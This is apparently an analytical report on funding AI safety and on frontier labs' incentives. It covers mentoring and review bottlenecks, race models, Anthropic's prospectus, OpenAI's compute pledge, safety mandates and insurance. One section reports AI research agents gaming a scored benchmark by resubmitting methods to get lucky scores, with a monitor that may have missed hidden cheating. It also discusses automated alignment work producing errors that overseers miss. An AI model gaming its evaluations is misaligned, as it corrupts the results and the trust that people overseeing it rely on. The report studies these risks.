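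Some programmes were also short of money. AI Safety Camp wrote that with more funds it would have paid up to $78,000 more in stipends to members of its tenth edition. Among MATS's early alumni, however, 30% said they would have come without any stipend, so higher stipends there might mostly go to people who would take part anyway. The survey covered only people who had attended on the existing stipend, so it left out anyone who couldn't afford to come.

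Money can also buy supervision, given enough time. A funder can pay a senior researcher's employer for one day a week of mentoring, or hire research managers to help with planning so that mentors can concentrate on technical questions. Training a new senior researcher takes years, so a funder that needs results next year faces a real shortage of mentors, but that shortage is partly a result of earlier spending.

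A funder could test whether money or mentoring limits a programme by offering it ten more fully funded places, on condition that each fellow gets as much of a mentor's time as before. If the programme fills the places within a month, money was the limit. If it can't find enough mentors, the funder should pay for mentoring before more stipends.

### When nobody has time to read the proposals

Funders can also be short of people to judge research. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. It said in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong record, "due to limited evaluation capacity". It planned to open the programme to public applications later.

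Nominations save time because someone else has already done part of the assessment. They also favour people whom established researchers know, which is a serious drawback in a field trying to attract outsiders. One of FAR.AI's grantees, Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara, also appears several times in CAIS's list of researchers who used its cluster. He may well deserve both kinds of support, but if two funders each count all the papers of a researcher they both support, their combined total will overstate what they achieved.

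Reading more proposals can cost little compared with the grants. The Alignment Project received about 800 applications. If assessing each took three hours at $150 an hour, the total would be $360,000, or 3% of FAR.AI's $12 million. Finding people who can assess proposals well is harder, because they are often the senior researchers who also supervise newcomers and run projects.

Unspent money and slow replies suggest that assessment is the bottleneck. A funder can check this more directly by giving a full review to 50 randomly chosen applications that it would normally reject after a quick look. If reviewers would fund ten of them, the funder is losing good projects and should hire more assessors, but if they would fund none, the quick look works well enough.

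### Can AI systems do the work of scarce staff?

If AI systems can do safety research, some of these shortages will matter less. Chen and colleagues tested whether they can in August 2026, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and sent the code to an automated monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model, and a separate program scored it. All five could read each other's results before trying again.

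The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving just one. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

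For seven of the ten, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. Keeping the best also rewards luck. If 150 useless methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would typically look about 5 points better than it was. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea improved the results without failing the test of general ability, a problem that a researcher might have fixed after running even one experiment.

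Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced mentor's suggestions may add little on problems with good benchmarks. People still had to choose the problems and the benchmarks. When agents improved their score on only one benchmark, the results didn't carry over to others.

A second monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed well-hidden cheating.

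The agents have also worked on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 brought the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. These scores cover only the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements in any of their experiments would last through long further training on other tasks.

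Funders should give extra weight to replications by other groups, because Anthropic sells the model that did the research. Most of the study is cheap to replicate, since Chen and colleagues published their code and used small models that anyone can download. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, plus chip rental.

All of this research had a score to improve, but much alignment work has none, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing such work could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Developers would then believe that an unsafe system was safe. Buying more such automated research could increase this false confidence, because developers would see many results that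 agree but share the same mistake.

### From salaries to compute

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent. If agents can do a researcher's work for close to that price, the best use of a grant changes. Suppose that testing one safety method takes 20 hours of work and $100 of computing time, and that a senior researcher, also paid $150 an hour, needs two hours to check the result.

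| Cost of one test | A person does the work | An agent does it, a person checks every result | An agent does it, a person checks one result in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research work | $3,000 | $80 | $80 |
| Chip time | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Checking | $300 | $300 | $30 |
| Total | $3,400 | $480 | $210 |
| Tests for $100,000 | 29 | 208 | 476 |

When people do the research, a group whose staff are already busy can't do much with another $1,000 of compute. When AI agents do it, the same $1,000 pays for five or six more tests, including both the research work and the chip time. Agents therefore make an extra compute grant more valuable and an extra junior salary less valuable.

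But senior researchers become more valuable too. In the example, the research funded by a $100,000 grant takes about 58 hours to check when people do it, and about 416 hours when agents do it and a person checks everything. A funder that moved its whole budget into compute would soon have more results than anyone could check. Checking one in ten results takes much less time, but is reasonable only if mistakes are easy to spot and don't do much damage.

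MATS's budgets have already moved towards compute. The table shows monthly amounts per fellow for three rounds that MATS advertised for 2026 and after.

| Round | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 44% |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| MATS, following round, technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 | Up to 71% |

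Fellows may be using more AI agents, or their experiments may need larger models, so the figures don't prove that machines are replacing people. But they suggest that a two-year-old grant budget could now have the wrong balance between salaries and compute. A funder can let grantees move money between the two without asking permission, and require them to report how many hours people spent checking the results.

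## How incentives in AI labs differ from those in other sectors

AI labs may respond to payment differently from schools, universities and medical researchers because they compete to build the most capable systems. If a lab spends an extra month testing a system, everyone shares the benefit of a safer system, but only that lab is delayed, and a rival may use the month to get ahead.

The table compares AI labs with five other kinds of organisation. The entries are broad generalisations, mostly about rich countries.

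| Organisation | What brings rewards | Who measures it | Who bears a failure | Does a rival gain when one holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | Enrolment and exam results | Exam boards and inspectors | Pupils | Hardly |
| University | Publications, grants and reputation | Journals and other researchers | The funder and the researcher | Yes, by publishing first |
| Drug company | Sales of approved drugs | A regulator, using trials the company pays for | Patients, and the company through lawsuits and lost sales | Yes, but the rival has to pass trials too |
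| Airline | Cheap and reliable flights | Customers, and regulators for safety | Passengers, crew, the airline and its insurers | A little, within the same safety rules |
| Nuclear operator | Electricity sold | Regulators, insurers and industry inspectors | People nearby, the operator and, through shared liability, other operators | Hardly |
| AI lab | Revenue, investment and a lead in capability | Customers, public benchmarks and the lab's own tests | Users, outsiders and, in a catastrophe, everyone, including rivals | Yes, it may take customers, staff and the lead |

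Drug companies, like AI labs, race to reach the market first. But the regulator requires every drug company to run trials, so one that does the required testing doesn't lose its place to one that skips it. American AI labs have agreed to outside audits only voluntarily, in the White House Accord of September 2026.

In nuclear power, as in AI, one company's failure can harm the others. In the United States, all reactor operators share the bill if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, so each has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But an AI lab, unlike a power station, can take much of the market if a rival slows down.

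Because of this competition, a payment for safety work that slows one lab may also change how fast its rivals go. Funders have to count the rivals' response as part of the payment's effect.

### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Each lab also spends a fixed 5% on safety research and uses the remainder to serve customers.

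More capability research shortens the takeoff period and leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan is mainly concerned with catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them.

In words, each lab tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (value of market leadership × chance of winning it + value the lab has anyway).

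Each month of delay reduces a lab's value by 0.25%, because money is worth less the later it arrives. Market leadership accounts for half of the industry's total value. A lab that reaches the market early is more likely to become the leader, but this isn't certain because customers can switch later. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of becoming the leader, compared with 33% if all three arrive at the same time.

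Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. The wait itself would reduce its expected value by 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points, a twentieth of 33%. Since half of its expected value depends on winning, this would reduce that value by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. Let V be the percentage by which a month's delay at all three labs would raise the chance of avoiding one. If that chance is 50% and V is 1%, for example, the chance rises to 50.5%. A delay at one lab achieves only a third as much, because the other two continue as before. The lab therefore waits only if

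V / 3 > 2.75%, or V > 8.25%.

A common rule would make all three labs wait together, so none would lose its place, and the rule would deliver the whole of V. The delay would then be worthwhile for the labs if V were above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

In Gan's main scenario, the faster the labs go, the more a month's delay is worth. They speed up until this value, V, reaches their threshold, and how fast they are going by then differs greatly between sets of incentives.

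| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

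The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The contest for market leadership explains 91% of that drop if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, while making labs count that danger first lowers it to 33%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

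The answers differ because the two causes reinforce each other, as complementary inputs do. Risk is 6% under a common rule. The contest alone adds 27 points, and ignoring most of the danger alone adds 6. When both causes are present, their interaction adds another 36 points (75 − 33 − 12 + 6), using the same calculation as for money and compute in a two-by-two trial. In this scenario, a policy that removed either cause would therefore eliminate more than half of the extra risk.

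One lab can achieve much less by itself. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Rivals slow down in this example, but Gan shows that they can also speed up after one lab makes a small cut, if market leadership is worth less relative to what each lab has whether or not it leads.

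The number of labs also matters. In the model, when two labs race, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, each uses 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%. Funding a new lab in the hope that it will behave more responsibly could therefore make the race worse.

### Where the numbers come from

These figures are scenario calculations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then set the market reward for arriving early at a level that would lead the labs in the model to spend that half. This method attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes can't explain, so the contest's large role is partly a result of the method.

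The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by only 21 percentage points. The contest explains 69% of that gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. On average, then, most of the gap at this level of danger comes from labs ignoring the danger they create for each other.

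The model stops fitting when the probability at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even if arriving first brought no reward. This is a serious limit, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff, so their figures are probably lower than the full-speed probability that belongs in the model.

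Gan also can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in less time, so each extra month spent with a dangerous system is riskier and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend half their compute on capability research would do better by spending either almost nothing on it or as much as possible. If Gan keeps the reward for arriving early at its original strength, the labs race at the 95% limit.

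The 69 months also seem unrealistic, because labs would have to spend less than a thousandth of their compute on capability research for almost six years, and it is hard to imagine governments enforcing that. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Economists have studied races of this kind since at least the patent-race models of 1979, and Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in 2016. In Gan's summary, they showed that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed amount of resources among more labs shifts those resources towards speed. Gan mainly adds an estimate of how much each cause contributes.

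Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in another 2026 model, in which two firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. The labs in Gan's model race even at a 75% risk, perhaps partly because they choose a research share at the start and keep it, so they can't slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

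### Do customers reward safety?

Gan leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the race. Some people think this money gives labs a good reason to be careful. A Fortune profile of Anthropic put this view in a heading, "Safety leads to sales". For example, a bank that gives an AI agent access to its payments needs to trust the agent, and could cancel the contract after one bad failure.

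Anthropic is unusually exposed to such decisions because it sells mainly to businesses. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the company's share prospectus, reports that five customers brought in 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would cut revenue by about 5% on average. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, while the company must keep paying for its computers.

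Customers mostly punish failures that they notice and that hurt them. A business will soon notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but it can't easily find out whether the same system hides a dangerous ability during tests. If someone used that ability against others, the business would bear only a small part of the harm.

Suppose a failure would damage a lab's reputation, costing it $1 billion in lost sales, and would cost other people $10 billion. A $20 million test would reduce the chance of the failure from 2% to 1%. The test would save the lab $10 million on average, which is half of what it costs, so the lab wouldn't run it for commercial reasons alone. But the test would also save other people $100 million on average. A funder could make the test worthwhile for the lab by offering slightly more than $10 million, though the money would only make a difference if the lab wasn't already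 going to run the test for other reasons.

Customers also reward capability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a co-founder of the AI Alignment Prize, thinks that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 partly because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is one commentator's opinion, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half that quarter. But if he is right, a lab that delays a better model for safety tests could lose customers within weeks.

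A reputation for safety may also help a lab hire. According to newmoney, Anthropic says its mission helps it attract talented staff, and warns investors that competitive pressure could pull it away from that mission. A lab known for careless releases might have to pay more for the same researchers.

Labs sometimes go slower than they could. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But better security also protects a lab's own models from theft, so this delay doesn't show that labs would accept one purely to protect outsiders.

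On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A public promise makes rushing more embarrassing, though outsiders would need to see the lab's tests and plans to know whether it had kept its word.

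### Anthropic's compute and its commitments

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus must describe a company's finances and management, so the filing gives an unusually detailed picture of one lab's incentives.

Anthropic shares a single pool of compute among training, research and customers, and moves it between them. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this served paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the compute, and Tom's Hardware gives no separate figure for safety research.

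In a week that Anthropic sampled in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the compute it used for AI research. If the same share applied to all training, research and internal use, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute in six months, or 4% of the total. This is only a rough guess, because Anthropic may have counted research more narrowly in July than Tom's Hardware did, but it is close to the 5% that Gan assumes.

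If safety and capability research draw on a single pool of compute, it would be hard to verify that a payment for safety compute had increased the amount used for safety. Suppose a government gave Anthropic $100 million for safety research. The company could run the promised experiments on chips it had already set aside for safety, then use the money for capability research. To detect this crowding out, the government would need to know what share of compute the lab had planned to use for safety before the payment and what share it used afterwards.

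The compute figures also suggest how much Anthropic values its future position. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.29 billion in revenue, almost $7 for each dollar it spent serving paying customers, and it reported that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. It could probably have earned more by moving compute from research to customers, although each extra dollar of compute would have brought in less than the average. This suggests that Anthropic does not allocate its chips for quick revenue alone, but it doesn't prove there is a race, because any technology company invests in future products.

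Long contracts add to the pressure to grow. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would still owe most of these payments if it delayed a model.

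Anthropic can afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice its commitments due within a year, and its listing raised about $79 billion more. It could less easily afford a pause of several years, like the one in Gan's common-rule scenario.

### How Anthropic pays and governs its leaders

Anthropic's two most senior executives receive most of their pay in shares. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, about three quarters of it in shares and options and $654,167 in salary. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received $16.41 million, with the same salary and share awards. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, got no new shares that year but held options granted when he was hired.

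In 2026 the board gave each of the Amodeis about 2.9 million more stock units, which turn into shares over time, and options to buy 1.4 million shares at $17.66 each. At the listing price of $83, each person's awards would be worth about $335 million. A 10% fall from that price would reduce their value by $36 million, about 26 times that person's current annual salary.

Financial Express mentions no award that depends on a safety result. The executives' stock awards vest over time, once the listing has taken effect. Anthropic can recover pay if it has to correct its accounts, but Financial Express describes no similar rule for a safety failure. The board may still consider safety when it decides how much to award.

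Owning shares gives executives some reason to avoid accidents, since a serious accident would lower the share price. But like investors in impact certificates, executives can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they may still favour a risky launch that is bad for society.

Anthropic's governance gives its directors more freedom to put safety before profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The trust's special share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

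Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on other directors and on most stockholder matters. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors. These investors can't outvote the founders or the trust. Shareholders at an ordinary company can replace directors who give up profits to be careful, but Anthropic's shareholders mostly can't.

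The trust is weaker than it may sound. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thinks it looks like a good general governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither the trust nor the committee removes competition from rivals. Trustees with no financial stake have no financial reason to favour speed, but they aren't paid more for choosing safety either.

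Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) values the pledge at the listing price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing or the recipients.

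Even if the founders keep their pledge, it only partly removes their reason to want a high share price. Their combined stake was worth about $140 billion at listing, or $20 billion each on average. If the price rose by 10%, a founder with an average stake would gain $2 billion, keep $400 million and give away $1.6 billion. A founder who cares about the charities would value the donated part of the gain too.

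The company itself has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal values them at roughly $74 billion, at $87.64 a share. If 1% of that went to AI safety each year, it would provide $740 million, equal to 40% of all the funding Manifund expects for 2026. Outside safety research could then depend heavily on the share price of a lab whose systems it is supposed to examine. Researchers who hope for a grant might also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

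### What lab pay does to safety research elsewhere

AI labs compete with universities and non-profits for the same people. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offers base salaries above $400,000 and competes with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for top researchers and engineers. The highest MATS stipend is $6,400 a month, which over a year is less than a fifth of that salary, although the stipend is for trainees.

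The gap is also large for experienced researchers. Oliver Habryka wanted the Long-Term Future Fund's stipends to be about 30% below industry pay. For someone who could earn $400,000 in a lab, the stipend would be $280,000, more than seven times the fund's average grant. Shares in the lab would widen the gap further.

The effect of this pay on safety staff is poorly documented. Fortune's figures don't show whether safety researchers at Anthropic earn as much as other researchers, or how many people at other labs have left safety work for better-paid capability work. Shares could also influence what a safety researcher recommends. Someone with $5 million of stock would lose $100,000 if a delayed launch lowered the price by 2%, so they might find it easier to believe the launch was safe. Many would probably give the same advice anyway, but a lab could reduce the problem by having people without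 shares review the most important decisions.

An outside group could raise pay to keep its staff, but that is expensive. Suppose it employs ten researchers at $200,000 each, and two leave for labs every year. If it raises everyone's salary to $300,000 and only one leaves, it spends another $1 million a year to keep one extra researcher, because it also pays more to the eight who would have stayed and the one who still leaves. It could instead make counter-offers only to people with a lab offer, but that would give others a reason to seek one.

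Independence may justify part of that cost. A researcher who joins a lab's safety team still works on safety, often with models that outsiders can't use. But the lab can decide which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in what they show. If the best outside researchers all moved to labs, governments and customers would have fewer people able to check the labs' claims.

High pay can also bring people back to non-profits. Fortune describes Anthropic as grappling with what could happen if its staff become extremely rich. Some may leave for easier lives or to start AI companies. Others may no longer need a salary and could work at a non-profit or fund one.

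Anthropic's listing offers a chance to study how wealth changes safety researchers' choices. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and most restrictions on the rest last up to 180 days, until May 2027. An evaluator could record where Anthropic's safety researchers work now, then check at the end of 2027 who has left and what they are doing. Comparing early employees, whose shares are worth more, with later hires in similar jobs would give a rough estimate of the effect of wealth. Early employees may have been more committed to safety when they joined, so the evaluator should compare how each group's rate of leaving changed after May, not just how many left.

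## Changing what AI labs are rewarded for

A lab that slows down for safety bears most of the cost and gets only part of the benefit. Governments, customers and insurers could change that by requiring safety work, paying for it, or making accidents more expensive for the lab. Labs can also commit themselves to safety work, as OpenAI tried to do by pledging compute.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

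In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team never got close to that, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings.

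OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of OpenAI's compute at 1–2%.

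Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Most said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

One source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The wording allowed very different amounts, and all of them would shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. The table assumes, for illustration, that this compute doubles every year.

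| Reading of the promise | Share of compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of that amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% of it for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. A useful pledge would therefore state the amount for each quarter as a share of current compute, let the safety team draw on it without asking permission, and name an outsider to check the records.

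Outsiders may also depend on staff to learn that a lab has broken its promises, so a lab that wants to be believed has to let its staff speak up when it breaks them. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done this and was changing the agreements.

### Requiring every lab to spend more on safety

A government could replace voluntary pledges with a requirement that every lab spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. Gan tests this in a scenario with three racing labs that each normally spend 5%.

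| Safety share required of every lab | Capability research by racing labs | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if a common rule also limits capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much compute doesn't make safety research five times as fast. Gan assumes that half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. At 25%, labs therefore learn

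0.5 + 0.5 × √(25/5) = 1.62

times as fast as at 5%.

The labs then undo part of the gain by speeding up capability research. When safety research makes development less dangerous, each month of delay prevents less harm, so labs have less reason to wait. If they kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations would give a probability of about 46%. Speeding up raises it to 53.6%, which cancels roughly a quarter of the rule's benefit. A limit on capability research would achieve far more than the rule does.

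In the 25% case, safety takes a quarter of the compute and capability research takes the rest, which leaves none for serving customers. A real lab needs income from customers, so it would probably speed up less than the model predicts. But a real lab could also meet the rule partly by relabelling capability research as safety research, which would make the rule weaker than it looks.

### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

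To meet a minimum safety share, a lab has to give something up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two options for what that should be, for a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In the paper, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible for a given loss of service to customers.

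Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. That delay gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives, but it also means living longer with the dangers of the current one.

In the main scenario, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Taking the compute only from customers raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. According to Gan, where the next small amount of safety compute should come from depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff period ends.

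| Use of the research chips after the takeoff period | Reduction in danger per unit of lost service, taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| They can all serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If all the chips can serve customers, finishing late causes large losses because customers also wait longer for that extra capacity, so it is better to take compute from customers now. If the chips suit only training, customers lose less by waiting, and the lab should take compute from capability research too. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period.

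If the lab spends more than about 64% of its compute on research, each further percentage point adds less to its speed, and the lab loses less by taking compute from research in both cases. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which would suggest taking compute from capability research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, and the equivalent for 2025 was 62%, below the threshold. The threshold also falls to 42.9% if customers value extra compute almost as much as the compute they already have.

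Timing matters about as much as the source. If the lab puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and then gradually reduces that share, the probability falls to 51%, with the same loss of service and no delay to any model. Early safety research protects against every later model, and customers lose less at that stage because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

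This model barely accounts for rivals beyond limiting any delay to 12 months. In a race, a lab would resist losing research compute much more strongly than losing some service to customers. The regulator would also have to see how the lab uses its chips. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even a willing lab might not have the records an auditor would need.

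### Subsidies and paying customers

Labs also do too little safety research because their rivals can use the results. For example, a method might cost $10 million to develop and save each of three labs $6 million in accidents. It would be worth $18 million to the labs together, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $4 million. A subsidy of slightly more than $4 million would make it worthwhile for one lab to develop the method, or the three labs could split the cost equally. The funder should require the subsidized lab to publish the method, because otherwise the other two would not benefit.

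Labs in a race have another reason not to share their safety methods, since a method that makes a rival's models more reliable may also help the rival win customers. It is also hard to tell whether a subsidy has merely replaced safety research the lab would have funded anyway, because the lab's projects draw on the same pool of chips. Subsidies for universities and non-profits avoid both problems, though their researchers may lack access to the latest models.

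More productive safety research can also encourage labs to speed up. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. A subsidy that made safety research more productive would still reduce the risk in this scenario, but by about three quarters as much as if the labs had not responded.

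Customers could pay for safety too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gave a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation would suffer. Both the AI company and the agency can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

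In simplified notation, an agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b / nᵝ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of errors before much training, n is the amount of useful safety data, and β is how easily the model learns from it. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the extra cost of errors. The agency's own data counts for more than general data from the AI company, because it is closer to the agency's work.

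Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits. A safer chatbot lowers a business's costs, which helps it take sales from its competitors. The AI company that sells the chatbot may invest too little, because it chooses its safety spending before it bargains over prices and doesn't get paid for the whole benefit. If it spent $3 million on training that saved its customers $5 million, and bargaining gave it half of that saving, it would lose $500,000.

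A large buyer could solve this problem by agreeing on a price for the extra training before the AI company does the work. A minimum standard would also raise safety spending in the model, but a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the company out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, and it has only one AI company, so it leaves out races between companies. It also assumes that safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. The results therefore don't show that customers would pay to protect everyone else.

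### Making labs buy insurance

Before any accident happens, an insurer can charge a lab for the danger it creates for outsiders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this is most useful for accidents that harm people who aren't the company's customers. Customers already punish companies for faulty products. Without insurance, a company may also ignore damage too large for it to ever pay for.

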